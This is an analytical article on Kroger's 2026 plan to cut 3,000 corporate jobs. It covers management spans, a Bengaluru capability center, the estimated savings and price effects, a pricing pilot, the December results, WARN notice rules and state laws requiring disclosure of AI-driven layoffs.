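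Foran first complained that operating costs had grown faster than sales, which he called "not acceptable". But on the same call, chief financial officer David Kennerley said that the latest rise in those costs, as a share of sales, came mainly from extra store hours, training and new uniforms. The rise is therefore not evidence that Kroger's offices were overstaffed. Foran's other argument, about speed, is stronger because a long chain of managers can slow decisions regardless of its cost.

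### How larger teams remove managers

Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager. If a company increases it, the same staff need fewer managers and fewer levels of management below the chief executive.

If every manager had five direct reports, a number invented for illustration, Kroger's 8,200 corporate roles would include about 8,200 ÷ 5 = 1,640 managers. This is because everyone except the chief executive reports to one manager. The other 6,560 people would manage nobody.

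Kroger now raises the span to eight and keeps all 6,560 of those people. Dividing 6,560 by eight would give too few managers, because managers need managers too. If M is the number of managers, their teams have to hold 6,560 + M people, so 8 × M = 6,560 + M. This gives:

M = 6,560 ÷ 7 ≈ 937 managers

Kroger would eliminate about 700 management jobs, which is under a quarter of 3,000.

It would also lose a layer of management. With teams of five, about 1,312 managers supervise the staff who manage nobody, 262 supervise those managers, 52 come above them, and 10 report to the chief executive. With teams of eight, there are three layers instead of four, with 820, 103 and 13 managers. About 490 of the 700 lost jobs are in the lowest layer, among people who each run one small team. Most managers are near the bottom of a company, so most of the job losses are there rather than among senior executives.

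Fewer layers also mean fewer handoffs. Suppose a planner wants to try a discount that needs the chief executive's approval, and each manager takes two working days to pass the request on. Going from four layers to three would cut the wait from eight days to six. But a manager with eight direct reports has more requests to read than one with five, and if each manager now took two and two-thirds days, the wait would be eight days again. To speed up decisions, Kroger would probably also have to let lower-level managers approve more of them, which it could do without cutting anyone.

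### How many of the 3,000 jobs this could explain

The number of jobs a company can cut by making teams larger depends heavily on how small the teams are now. The table repeats the calculation for four hypothetical starting points, each time raising the span to eight and leaving the rest of the staff unchanged.

| Reports per manager at the start | Managers at the start | Managers with eight reports each | Jobs removed | Share of 3,000 |
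|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,733 | 781 | 1,952 | 65% |
| 4 | 2,050 | 879 | 1,171 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,640 | 937 | 703 | 23% |
| 6 | 1,367 | 976 | 391 | 13% |

Even if a third of Kroger's office staff were managers, which would be a high share, reorganizing into teams of eight would not eliminate 3,000 jobs. Many of the cuts would still have to come from staff who don't manage anyone.

The size of that remainder can be estimated from the number of roles left at the end of the plan. If 5,200 remain and every manager has eight reports, Kroger would need 650 managers and have 4,550 other staff. If managers start with five reports each, that is a cut of 990 managers and 2,010 other staff. About 290 of the managers would go only because there were fewer people left to supervise. Kroger would have to stop, automate or relocate the work of the 2,010 other staff.

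Every eliminated management job counts as a saving in these figures. But a company can turn a manager into a specialist without a team, which shortens the chain of command while leaving payroll nearly the same. Larger teams also leave managers less time for each employee. A manager who spends 10 hours a week coaching can give five people two hours each, but eight people only an hour and a quarter each.

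Middle management is also a route upward for people who start in the stores. In *Kroger (NYSE: KR) Posts $662M Quarterly Profit*, Scott (2026) reports that Theo Wold, a White House domestic policy official under Donald Trump, has argued that eliminating these jobs quietly closes that route. Kroger has relied on promotion from within. Former chief executive Rodney McMullen started as a stock clerk, and in March 2026 chairman Ron Sargent praised newly promoted heads of Kroger's regional divisions as products of the company. Part of the route runs through store management, which the October plan does not cut, so Wold's objection applies most to store employees who hope to move into an office career.

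### How a capability center works

A capability center, often called a global capability center or GCC, is an office that a company owns in a lower-cost country, where its own employees do work for the whole firm. If Kroger outsourced its invoice processing, it would pay another firm to hire and manage the clerks, whereas in a capability center Kroger hires and manages the staff itself.

Owning the office instead of outsourcing the work makes no difference to an accountant in Cincinnati whose job goes to India, but it gives Kroger more control over how people work and who sees its data, and it keeps what the staff learn inside the company. It also carries more risk, because Kroger has to find an office, recruit people in a labor market it may not know well, and keep paying them when there is little to do. Kroger can end an outsourcing contract when the term expires, but closing its own office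 means another round of layoffs.

A company usually moves work one process at a time. Managers choose a process, such as reconciling store bank deposits, and write down each step, including what to do when something goes wrong. The new office hires people, who watch the existing team and then do the work alongside it. Once their results are good enough, they take over and the company eliminates the original jobs. During the overlap the company pays both teams, so in the early months it usually saves less than the difference in salaries.

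Other US grocers set up such offices in Bengaluru before Kroger. Albertsons Companies India, part of the chain that Kroger tried to buy, advertises jobs at a capability center there. So does Giant Eagle, whose Indian team uses data and analytics to support more than 400 stores. Kroger has agreed to buy Giant Eagle, and the purchase was still pending in October, according to EconoTimes' *Kroger Targets 3% Comparable Sales Growth in 2029, Keeps 2026 Outlook* (2026). If it goes through, Kroger may end up with two Bengaluru offices doing similar work and some duplication to remove.

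Larger retailers seem to use their Indian offices for more than routine tasks. An unsigned article by SSF Global describes a Walmart team that works on demand forecasting and restocking, and a Target team that influences which products the chain sells and at what price. According to the article, the home improvement chain Lowe's has had its Indian center since 2014. The article is a weak source, but it fits the defense of the cuts written by Brittain Ladd, a retail expert and former Kroger consultant. Ladd argued that Kroger had put off outsourcing and technology decisions that many competitors made a decade earlier, and had little choice but to change. If he is right, Kroger is adopting an old practice late, and the timing has more to do with its own delays than with recent advances in AI.

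### What Kennerley told investors

Kroger announced the "Kroger Global Capability Center" on 5 March, seven months before the October memo. In Kroger's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Kennerley said the center was meant to simplify decisions, raise productivity and get things done faster. Work had already started. He expected "modest benefits in 2026" and more significant ones in 2027 and 2028, and he named e-commerce and purchasing as the main sources of additional savings in the first year.

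*Kroger to lay off 3,000 US corporate workers while expanding operations* (Sunil, 2026) attributes these remarks to Foran, but in Kroger's transcript Kennerley makes them. The difference matters a little for the history of the plan, because Foran had been chief executive for less than four weeks and Kroger almost certainly began planning the center before he arrived. Foran mentioned the center only later in the call, as one of several opportunities, when an analyst asked about savings.

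Kennerley did not mention India in March, but he did on 20 October at the Investor Update, Kroger's presentation to shareholders in New York. *Kroger axes 3,000 US corporate jobs while hiring for dozens of positions* (Zilber, 2026) reports that he described an operation in Bengaluru, now called the Kroger Capability Center, that would bring corporate functions together and use technology and AI to streamline them. Kroger expected "moving the work" to save money "from the outset". The new operating model would affect about 3,000 employees outside the stores.

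Zilber quotes only those two phrases directly from Kennerley, but they give some indication of what causes the savings. If the money comes from moving the work, and comes from the start, then Kroger can save without waiting for AI to make anyone more productive. This is consistent with the more cautious forecast from March, since early savings can still be modest while Kroger hires people and pays for overlapping teams. The larger benefits Kennerley expected in 2027 and 2028 would fall within the three years of the job cuts and count toward Kroger's target of about $4 billion in annualized cost savings by 2029.

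Eight days earlier, Foran had said that Kroger would eliminate 3,000 corporate roles, so both men were probably talking about the same reduction. The matching figures do not prove that Kroger is moving 3,000 jobs to India, as some readers have concluded. Zilber's paraphrase links the 3,000 to the new operating model, which could include fewer layers, merged departments and new software as well as the center. A manager whose layer is removed is one of the affected employees even if nobody in Bengaluru takes over the work.

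Kroger has not disclosed how many US jobs will move. Scott (2026), in *Kroger (NYSE: KR) Bangalore Expansion Promises Investor Savings*, reports that the company also declined to say how many people it would eventually employ in Bengaluru or which departments would lose the most work. Scott's later article, from 6 December, has no figures for any of these either. In the hypothetical example above, if making teams larger eliminated 700 jobs and the total stayed at 3,000, at most 2,300 could move to India. The number would be lower if AI took over some of the work or Kroger stopped doing it.

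### The jobs in Bengaluru

The job advertisements are the most concrete evidence of what Kroger wants the center to do. In November Sunil found nearly 30 Kroger job titles on the recruitment site Talent500, all in Bangalore, the older name for Bengaluru, with similar listings on LinkedIn. The titles included:

- senior real estate portfolio specialist
- senior audit analyst
- supply chain analyst
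- lead financial analyst
- logistics operations specialist

Scott sorts the openings into finance, supply chain, real estate and data analytics. Kroger's corporate offices in the United States also perform these functions, so at least some of the new employees will probably take over existing work. In real estate, someone has to visit a site before Kroger builds a store on it, but a specialist with access to the documents can track leases from anywhere. With about 2,700 supermarkets, Kroger has a great many leases, with renewal dates, rent increases and repair duties to follow.

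The nearly 30 openings equal about 1% of the 3,000 jobs Kroger plans to cut, but the center may be larger than that count suggests. One advertisement can cover several vacancies, and Kroger had been working on the center since at least March, so it may have filled other jobs earlier. Three of the five titles are for senior or lead positions. New offices often recruit experienced people first and have them build the teams, so a larger round of junior hiring could follow.

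The advertisements also do not show that each new job replaces an American one. Kroger may want data analysts in Bengaluru for projects that nobody in Cincinnati now works on. Checking this would require comparing the openings with the departments that receive layoff notices, and Kroger has not identified those departments.

### Combining relocation with AI

Relocation does not require AI, but it can make AI easier to introduce, because an AI agent needs much the same preparation as a new team. Before a team in India can take over a process, Kroger has to document it, decide who may approve what, and give the team access to the necessary records.

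Suppose four of Kroger's regional divisions each handle supplier discounts differently. Experienced clerks would remember the differences, but a newcomer in Bengaluru or an AI agent would struggle with them. If Kroger adopted one written procedure before the move, it would eliminate some work immediately and have fewer exceptions to explain to an agent later.

A new office also makes it easier for Kroger to turn saved hours into fewer jobs, because it can hire fewer people there from the start.

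In the earlier example of the invoice team, AI reduced the number of clerks needed from 20 to 11. The number of American jobs lost to AI can depend on whether Kroger introduces it before or after moving the work. If Kroger introduces the AI in Cincinnati and then moves the 11 remaining jobs to Bengaluru, Cincinnati loses nine jobs to AI and 11 to relocation. If Kroger moves all 20 jobs first and introduces the AI a year later, Cincinnati loses all 20 to relocation, and the nine jobs AI replaces are in India. Either way, Kroger ends up with 11 clerks in Bengaluru. If it makes both changes at once, the order of events can't show how many of the 20 jobs were lost to AI.

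Cheaper labor can also weaken the case for AI. In an invented example, a clerk costs $75,000 a year in Cincinnati and $25,000 in Bengaluru, and an AI agent costs $40,000 a year for each clerk's job it replaces. The agent saves $35,000 per job in Cincinnati but costs $15,000 more than the clerk in Bengaluru. Once the work has moved, Kroger would have less reason to automate it, though AI prices may well fall far enough to change that. Kroger's decision to build a new office and fill it with people suggests that it expects to need human staff for much of this work for at least a few years.

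### New handoffs and other risks

Ehsan (2026), in *Kroger Is Spending $5 Billion to Cut Prices*, points out that the two parts of the plan can conflict, because Foran wants fewer handoffs and sending work abroad can add them. Kroger would also be adding them while it changes its prices.

The time difference slows each of these handoffs. Bengaluru is nine and a half hours ahead of Cincinnati in summer and ten and a half in winter. If a buyer in Cincinnati notices a wrong supplier cost at 3 p.m. in December, it is 1:30 a.m. in Bengaluru. Unless the center has a night shift, the buyer waits until the next day for an answer. A problem that a colleague down the hall might have settled in ten minutes can take three days if it needs three exchanges.

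The time difference between Cincinnati and Bengaluru is useful for some work, because a team in India can check yesterday's invoices or prepare a sales report while it is night in Cincinnati. It makes work that involves many small questions harder, such as planning a promotion with buyers, suppliers and stores. Kroger could reduce this problem by moving whole processes, so that one team can finish a job without asking another, and by giving the Bengaluru staff authority to decide ordinary cases.

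Kroger could also lose knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced clerk may know that a certain dairy always sends its credit notes late, or that two stores with similar names share a supplier account. People who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to pass such things on, and some of the best may leave before the handover. Kroger would then discover what it had lost only when mistakes occurred, perhaps months after it had recorded the savings.

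Removing management layers while moving work to Bengaluru makes the move harder to manage. A manager whose team has grown from five people to eight may also have to train new colleagues in another country and check their work. The managers who lose their jobs may be the ones who knew whom to call when a process broke down. Kroger has three years for the plan, so it could move a few processes and see how they perform before eliminating more management jobs. If it needs the savings sooner, it will have less time to test the changes this way.

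Hiring in India could also hurt Kroger's reputation. *Kroger faces backlash over plan to cut 3,000 US corporate jobs* (Miller, 2026) describes strong criticism on social media.

Kroger has addressed these risks only indirectly in public. Kennerley came closest to addressing handoffs when he claimed in March that the center would speed up decisions, but he did not explain how an office on the other side of the world would do that. Scott reports that Foran told employees the restructuring would "move vital resources closer to the customer". This is compatible with opening an office in India, because Foran was also promising to redirect spending to store employees, and Kroger can move money into its stores while it moves accounting work overseas. His answer explains what Kroger wants to do with the savings, but not how a buyer in Cincinnati will get a quick reply from Bengaluru.

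## How much the cut saves and where the money goes

Kroger plans to lower its yearly costs by about $4 billion by 2029 and to invest $5 billion in "customer value" over the same period. Cutting 3,000 corporate jobs would supply a small part of that money. At $100,000 to $200,000 per role, the cut would save $300 million to $600 million a year, or perhaps $250 million to $500 million after Kroger pays replacement staff in India. If Kroger passed all of that on to shoppers, prices would fall by 17 to 34 cents per $100 of groceries.

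### The plan Kroger gave investors

Foran presented his first multi-year plan at the Investor Update on 20 October. Ehsan reports that Kennerley called the $5 billion "the largest single driver in this plan" and "entirely self-funded". Kennerley presumably meant that savings would cover it, so Kroger would not have to borrow or accept lower profits.

The main figures cover different periods, which makes them easy to confuse.

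| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Customer value investment | $5 billion | Total through 2029 |
| Cost savings | About $4 billion | Per year, by 2029 |
| Added sales from 110 new stores | About $7 billion | Per year, once the stores mature |
| Comparable sales growth | About 3% | In 2029 |
| Growth in adjusted EBITDA | 3–6% | Per year, 2027–2029 |
| Growth in adjusted earnings per share | 7–11% | Per year, 2027–2029 |

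EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. None of the three growth targets includes the pending $1.65 billion purchase of Giant Eagle and its 197 stores.

Kroger intends to spend the $5 billion, though some reports wrongly describe it as a spending cut. It is a total for the whole period, while the $4 billion in savings is a yearly rate. If the savings rose steadily from zero at the beginning of 2027 to a rate of $4 billion a year at the end of 2029, they would average $2 billion a year and total $6 billion, which is $1 billion more than the planned spending. If Kroger reached the same rate but most of the savings came in 2029, the total could fall short of $5 billion.

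Ehsan sees a tension in Kroger promising lower prices and faster earnings growth at once, just after a quarter with almost no sales growth. Kroger can do both if the savings arrive before or alongside the price cuts, but if they arrive later, profits will fall in the meantime. Investors reacted calmly. The stock rose as much as 2.6% on the day of the presentation, closed down 0.11%, and gained 1.83% the next day.

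It is less clear what the $5 billion will buy. Ehsan lists lower everyday prices, simpler promotions, better merchandising, updated store formats and larger loyalty programs. *Kroger to open 110 stores; unveils three updated formats* (Wilson, 2026) describes the same sum as an investment in stores, operations, e-commerce and media. Ehsan's version fits Kennerley's words better, but in both accounts price cuts are only part of the total.

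The new stores probably have their own budget. Kroger will redirect capital investment toward them, according to *Kroger bets on lower prices and simpler deals to drive growth* (Inklebarger, 2026). Quartr's *The Kroger Co (KR) Q3 2026 earnings summary*, which covers what Kroger calls the third quarter of 2025, puts that year's capital spending at $3.6–3.8 billion. Three years at that rate would total about $11 billion.

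About half of the $4 billion in savings should come from the cost of goods, mainly what Kroger pays suppliers for the products it sells. If we assume for illustration that goods cost Kroger about three-quarters of its $147.6 billion in annual sales, saving $2 billion would mean paying about 1.8% less for them. Office salaries fall mostly in the other half, along with store labor, transport and other operating costs.

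The sales target is a smaller increase over Kroger's 2026 forecast of 0.2–0.8% than it appears. The forecast excludes only fuel, while the target also excludes pharmacy, as EconoTimes points out. Lower Medicare drug prices therefore reduce only the 2026 figure.

Kroger's new earnings target of 7–11% growth is more demanding than the earlier goal of 8–11% that Wilson compares it with. The earlier goal included the dividend yield, according to EconoTimes, and the new one does not. At late October's share price and the dividend Kroger set in December, the yield is about 2.4%. Adding that to the new target gives roughly 9–13%.

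### What 3,000 jobs are worth

Kroger has not published a figure for how much cutting the corporate jobs will save. It said its cost savings would fund customer value and growth, but it did not link the savings from the job cuts to the $5 billion.

An estimate therefore has to assume what a corporate employee costs. A reasonable range is $100,000 to $200,000 a year, including salary, bonus, health insurance, payroll taxes and equipment. The average would be near the low end if most of the employees were clerks and junior analysts, and near the high end if many were managers and software engineers. At that range, cutting 3,000 jobs would save $300 million to $600 million a year once all the jobs are gone, or 7.5% to 15% of the $4 billion.

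Some of that money will go to the people who take over the work. The next calculation assumes that half of the 3,000 jobs move to Bengaluru and that an employee there costs a third as much as one in the United States. Kroger has disclosed neither number.

| | At $100,000 per role | At $200,000 per role |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from 3,000 US roles | $300 million | $600 million |
| Cost of 1,500 staff in India | $50 million | $100 million |
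| Net saving per year | $250 million | $500 million |
| Share of the $4 billion | 6% | 13% |
| Net saving per $100 of sales | 17 cents | 34 cents |

The result doesn't depend much on how many jobs move to India. If none moved, cutting the 3,000 jobs would save 20 to 41 cents per $100 of sales. If 2,000 moved, it would save 16 to 32 cents. AI software costing $40,000 a year per job replaced would reduce the saving by only $20 million, even if it replaced 500 jobs.

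Kroger paid about $47,000 per person in severance in August 2025, so 3,000 layoffs on the same terms would cost about $141 million. That one-time cost would equal three to seven months of the full net saving, which would continue every year. The cost would be lower if some employees resigned or retired first.

The job cuts would save less by 2029 than the yearly figure suggests, because Kroger will not make them all at once. If it removes the jobs at a steady pace, an average of 1,500 will be gone over the three years. Net savings would total $375 million to $750 million before severance and $234 million to $609 million after it. The amount left after severance would pay for 5% to 12% of the $5 billion. Even if employees cost twice the high estimate, Kroger would have to fund most of the $5 billion in other ways.

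The cuts matter more to shareholders than to shoppers. Kroger expects an adjusted operating profit of $5.0–5.2 billion in 2026, about 3.5% of sales. Because that margin is thin, a saving of $250 million to $500 million would raise operating profit by 5% to 10% if Kroger kept all of it. If Kroger instead used all of it to lower prices across everything it sells, they would fall by a third of one percent at most.

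Kroger could also lose more than it saves if it cuts the wrong people. Its buyers and category planners are corporate staff, and the plan relies on better purchasing for about $2 billion a year. If the cuts weakened those teams enough to raise the cost of goods by 0.25%, Kroger would pay suppliers about $275 million more a year, which would wipe out the low estimate of the net saving. Kroger can avoid this by cutting jobs outside those teams.

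### How much shoppers would notice

An analyst quoted by Stan said the savings might take only cents off a basket. This is consistent with the estimate above, since a reduction of 17 to 34 cents per $100 would take 25 to 51 cents off a $150 weekly shop. Spread over Kroger's 63 million households, the net saving is $4 to $8 per household per year.

The analyst's remark, which Stan published four days before the Investor Update, fairly describes the job cuts but would understate the whole plan. Savings of $4 billion a year equal $2.71 per $100 of sales. The $5 billion, spread over three years at current sales, equals about $1.13 per $100. A family that spends $150 a week would get roughly $1.70 of value from it each week, though some of that would come as loyalty rewards or better stores.

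Kroger could lower some prices more than others. If it put the whole net saving from the job cuts into products that make up a tenth of its sales, it could reduce their prices by 1.7% to 3.4%. A $5 box of cereal among them would cost 8 to 17 cents less. Shoppers know the usual price of milk or eggs better than that of baking powder, so a retailer can improve its reputation for value by cutting a few well-known prices.

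Lower shelf prices also don't always mean customers pay less. Foran told investors that Kroger's promotions had become "overly complicated" and that shoppers' "perception of our price position weakened", Inklebarger reports. Suppose Kroger sells a jar of pasta sauce for $5, or $4 on sale, and customers buy half of their jars on sale. They pay $4.50 on average. If Kroger replaces the promotion with an everyday price of $4.50, the shelf price drops by 10% but its revenue per jar stays the same. Customers who always waited for the sale pay 50 cents more per jar, while those who always paid full price save 50 cents. Outsiders would need to know what customers pay after discounts to judge how much Kroger has cut prices.

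In Marketplace's *Kroger’s quarterly earnings were flat. Are shoppers trading down?* (2026), Bobby Gibbs, a partner at the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, says people love a deal but also notice what they pay for the whole basket. If that is right, simpler promotions alone will not win back many shoppers. Saving 50 cents on a $150 shop is also unlikely to persuade anyone to leave Walmart or Aldi, so the larger savings from suppliers matter much more to Kroger's strategy than the office cuts.

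### The pricing pilot

Kroger's best evidence that lower prices will bring in customers comes from a pilot. Mary Ellen Adcock, its chief merchant, said that sales grew about 2.3 percentage points faster at stores that had used the new prices for a full year than at the rest of the chain. If sales at the other stores grew by 1%, for example, sales at the pilot stores grew by about 3.3%.

A gap of that size would be valuable. Kroger plans to introduce the lower prices in about 250 stores by the end of 2026 and in roughly 450 more in 2027. If all 700 stores were of average size and their sales growth rose by 2.3 points, growth across the chain would rise by about 0.6 points. Each store's boost would also be temporary. After a year, its sales would be compared with sales that already reflect the lower prices, so the faster growth would continue only if more customers kept coming.

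It is unclear how much of the gap came from the new prices, because Kroger does not explain in its published account how it chose the stores. Companies often test ideas where they expect success, such as in a growing suburb or a store with a strong manager, and those stores might have outgrown the chain anyway. For example, if the pilot stores had already been growing 1.5 points faster than the chain in the year before the test, the new prices would have added only about 0.8 points.

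Kroger has also been adding store hours and training, and if the pilot stores got more of either, some of their growth would come from better service. Some of their new customers may have come from a nearby Kroger that still had the old prices. That would raise sales at the pilot store and lower them at the other, widening the gap without bringing Kroger any new business.

Adcock's figure compares the pilot stores only with the rest of the chain. A better test would pair stores that had similar sales trends, prices and competitors, randomly choose one store in each pair to get the new prices, and compare how growth changed in the two groups. Kroger may have done something like this internally, since 84.51° could do it well.

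Even a well-run test might not predict the results of a national rollout, because Walmart can ignore a price cut at a few dozen supermarkets but may respond to one at 700. Walmart announced its own price cuts in August 2026, according to Marketplace.

Sales can also grow while profit falls. A hypothetical store sells $100 of groceries that cost it $75, leaving $25 to pay for staff, rent and everything else. It lowers its prices by 2%, and its sales rise by 2.3% compared with a similar store. Because each item now sells for less, the store has to sell about 4.4% more items. Its goods now cost $78.30 and its sales are $102.30, which leaves $24, or $1 less than before.

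This is why Kroger needs savings even if the pilot's results are entirely real. The job cuts would cover 17 to 34 cents of the missing dollar, while paying about 1.3% less for goods would cover all of it.

### The results of 3 December

On 3 December 2026, Kroger published its first results since the announcement. Identical sales without fuel rose by only 0.1% in the third quarter, compared with 2.6% a year earlier (Kroger, 2025). Total revenue was $34.87 billion. Online sales rose by 16% while overall sales barely grew, so customers probably spent less in the stores than a year before.

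Adjusted earnings per share rose 17%, from $1.05 to $1.23, and Kroger raised its full-year forecast from $5.10–5.30 to $5.20–5.35, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kroger Q3 2026* (2026). Foran said cost savings were ahead of plan and fully funding investments in customer value and employees' wages.

The job cuts came too late to be an important cause. The quarter ended on 7 November (Kroger, 2026), less than four weeks after Foran's memo and before the first layoff notices. Kroger could have saved a little earlier by leaving jobs vacant. If it had left 200 corporate positions costing $150,000 a year each unfilled for the whole 12-week quarter, it would have saved about $7 million, or just over one cent per share before tax, out of an increase of 18 cents.

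The larger office cut of August 2025 does not explain the increase either, because Kroger made it in the second week of the year-earlier quarter and the $1.05 already included much of the saving.

Most of the increase in the forecast comes from accounting. Kroger values its stock by the last-in, first-out method, or LIFO, which assumes that a store sells its newest goods first. If Kroger buys one can of soup for $1.00 in spring and another for $1.05 in fall, then sells one, its cost under LIFO is $1.05. Using the older can's cost would make the profit five cents higher. When suppliers' prices rise less than Kroger expected, the LIFO charge shrinks and reported profit goes up, even without any change in its stores or offices.

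Adjusted operating profit excludes this effect. Kroger expects it to finish near the low end of its $5.0–5.2 billion forecast, and expects identical sales to finish near the low end of their forecast too. Marketplace reports that Kroger had to lower its expectations for the year, which is fair for sales, but Kroger raised its forecast for earnings per share.

According to 24/7 Wall St., Kroger paid suppliers less during the quarter, sold a more profitable mix of pharmacy products and made more money from online orders. The online gain stems from the warehouse closures under Sargent. In December 2025, Kroger said its e-commerce review should make that business profitable in 2026. Quartr puts the expected gain from the closures at $400 million in operating profit. That is about as much as all 3,000 corporate job cuts might save in a year, and it reached Kroger's accounts before any savings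 from those cuts.

Foran said savings were ahead of plan, which is good news for the self-funded price cuts. But those savings came from work Kroger had started earlier, so they are not evidence about the corporate restructuring.

Kroger also announced a new $2 billion program to buy back shares by the end of fiscal 2027 and raised its quarterly dividend to 39 cents per share. Buybacks raise earnings per share by dividing profit among fewer shares, which will help Kroger reach its 7–11% target even if total profit grows more slowly. The buyback program is at least four times as large as the estimated yearly net saving from the job cuts.

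It is hard to say where the money from the cuts will go, because Kroger does not keep the savings from office salaries in a separate account. The money could go toward lower prices, higher store wages or share buybacks. Even if the job cuts saved nothing, Kroger could pay for the same price reductions by buying back fewer shares.

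## The first layoff notices, the law and the public reaction

In the second half of November 2026, about six weeks after Foran's memo, Kroger started telling employees that they would lose their jobs. On 23 November Sunil reported that staff at the Cincinnati headquarters had begun to receive notices, and that Kroger would also cut jobs at its corporate offices in other cities. A Kroger spokesperson confirmed the notices the next day. According to Silverstein, the spokesperson linked them to the October plan but gave no further information.

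Kroger did not disclose how many people received a notice, which departments they work in or when the next round will come. It also does not appear to have announced severance terms, retraining or the number of cuts in Cincinnati. It gave more detail in August 2025, when it said it was cutting just under 1,000 jobs, about 200 of them in the Cincinnati area, according to Particle.news' *Kroger Cuts Nearly 1,000 Corporate Jobs in Restructuring*. The same share of the 3,000 new cuts would be about 600 Cincinnati jobs over three years, but that estimate is unreliable because Kroger may now be cutting different departments.

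### When a layoff requires public notice

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act could force Kroger to reveal some details of the layoffs. It requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' written notice of a large layoff to the affected workers or their union, the state, and the head of the local government.

Whether a layoff counts as large depends on how many people lose their jobs at one site. The company's national total doesn't matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, a primer for members of Congress, lists three main triggers:

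- a closing that costs at least 50 people their jobs
- a layoff of at least 50 people who make up at least 33% of the site's staff
- a layoff of 500 or more people at one site, whatever their share of the staff

The federal rules, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989) in the Code of Federal Regulations, count job losses over 30 days and exclude part-time employees and anyone who resigns, retires or is fired for misconduct. If Kroger doesn't replace an accountant who retires, it eliminates a role without adding to the WARN total.

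The rules also add up smaller layoffs at the same site over any 90 days, because with only a 30-day count a company could lay off 49 people every month and never give notice. An employer can avoid the combined count only by showing that the layoffs had separate causes and that it was not trying to evade the law. Foran presented moving an accounting team to India and removing a layer of managers in purchasing as parts of one plan, which would make it harder for Kroger to show that they had separate causes.

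The definition of a site can also matter. Neighboring buildings usually count as one site, while buildings farther apart count as one only if they serve the same purpose and share staff and equipment. Kroger's headquarters, its technology division and its data subsidiary, 84.51°, are all in Cincinnati. If they are three sites, Kroger could lay off 300 people at one and 150 at each of the others without reaching 500 at any of them.

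### Spreading 3,000 cuts over three years

If Kroger made all 3,000 cuts through layoffs at an even pace, it would lay off about 250 people every 90 days. The table shows when federal law would require a notice, using invented office sizes and assuming that everyone works full-time.

| Layoffs in 90 days | Federal notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All 250 at an office of 3,000, spread over many teams | No | 8% of the staff, and fewer than 500 people |
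| All 250 at an office of 700 | Yes | 36% of the staff |
| 60 at an office of 150, the rest scattered | Yes, at that office | 40% of the staff, and more than 50 people |
| 550 at an office of 3,000, because Kroger speeds up the plan | Yes | More than 500 people |

The second row shows the effect of the 90-day rule. About 83 people would leave in each 30-day period, or 12% of the office, which is too few to trigger a notice. Over 90 days, the layoffs would pass a third of the staff, which is enough to trigger one. A total of 250 layoffs would meet that threshold only in an office of about 757 people or fewer.

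Most of the plan could therefore go ahead without federal notice if the cuts fell on large offices. An office of 5,000 could lose 3,000 people at this pace, and even in the last 90 days the layoffs would affect only about 11% of the remaining staff.

The main exception is a closing, which under the federal rules can mean shutting down one "operating unit" inside a building that stays open. A unit can be a distinct work function. If Kroger shut a 60-person accounting team in Cincinnati within a month and moved its work to Bengaluru, it would probably have to give notice, even if thousands of people still worked in the same building. It would not have to give notice if it removed one manager from each of 60 departments, or if AI reduced a team of 20 invoice clerks to 11. Public notices are therefore more likely to reveal relocated work than management cuts or automation.

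Ohio has had its own layoff notice law since 30 September 2025, a month after Kroger's last big office cut. *Section 4113.31* (2025) of the Ohio Revised Code has two clauses that are hard to reconcile. One requires notice when an employer with at least 100 employees lays off 50 or more people at a single site within 30 days, without the federal condition that they make up at least a third of the site's staff. The other provides that the section does not set a different standard from federal law. At 250 layoffs every 90 days, or about 83 every 30 days, Kroger would meet the 50-person test if about 60% of them were at one Ohio site.

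Kaldor, Clark and Notestine, employment lawyers writing for the law firm Littler, read the Ohio law as mostly following the federal one but requiring notices to contain more. They are probably right, since the clause about standards is explicit. A cautious employer might still file a notice in a doubtful case, because it costs much less than a lawsuit.

Ohio's additions would help anyone trying to understand Kroger's plan, because they require most of the details Kroger left out in November. A notice to the state must give the number of affected employees, their job titles and departments, and "a detailed statement explaining the reason". It must also describe any steps to soften the effect, such as retraining.

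It is not clear whether Kroger has filed a WARN notice. Companies can warn employees of layoffs even when the law doesn't require it, and neither Sunil's account nor the spokesperson's statement mentions a filing. Ohio's job and family services department, which receives these notices, could confirm whether Kroger filed one. If the November layoffs fall under WARN, the affected jobs should not end before late January 2027.

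No federal agency checks whether employers comply. The Code of Federal Regulations leaves enforcement to the courts. Employees, their representatives or local governments can sue, but the Department of Labor has no standing in those cases. A laid-off analyst who believes Kroger split up a large layoff to avoid giving notice would need evidence of layoffs in other teams, which may be hard for an individual employee to get.

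### Laws on disclosing AI as a cause

Neither federal WARN nor Ohio's law requires an employer to disclose that AI caused a layoff. Ohio's "detailed statement" comes closest, but the law doesn't mention AI, and Kroger could perhaps meet the requirement by citing simpler operations and better technology. A few other states have gone further, as Giella (2026) describes in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

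New York added a question about AI to its WARN process in 2025, and over the next year or so no employer cited AI in its notice. But companies nationwide gave AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements.

The national count covers announced cuts, many of which may have fallen outside New York or been too small to require a notice there. Still, a total of zero is hard to explain if employers are as frank in legal filings as they are with investors. A company may gain from telling shareholders, but not a state labor department, that AI makes it more efficient. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney, blames the question itself. He told Giella that a checkbox would be of little use without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

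Connecticut's law, which took effect in October 2026, is the closest thing to a disclosure requirement already in force. Giella reports that it ties WARN notices to whether job losses stem from AI or other technological change, but she doesn't make clear how much an employer must disclose.

California's law is more specific but does not take effect until July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it as Senate Bill 951 on 30 September 2026, 12 days before Foran's memo. Employers will have to add information about AI to the layoff notices California already requires, and the state will publish a quarterly summary. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same. Employers whose layoffs are too small to require a notice now will therefore not have to provide the information about AI.

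The duty applies when AI or automated technology "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). This standard could be difficult to apply to a plan like Kroger's. If a team of 20 loses nine jobs to AI and 11 to relocation, the employer could argue that AI was not a substantial cause of the layoff as a whole, and the nine workers might reasonably disagree. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

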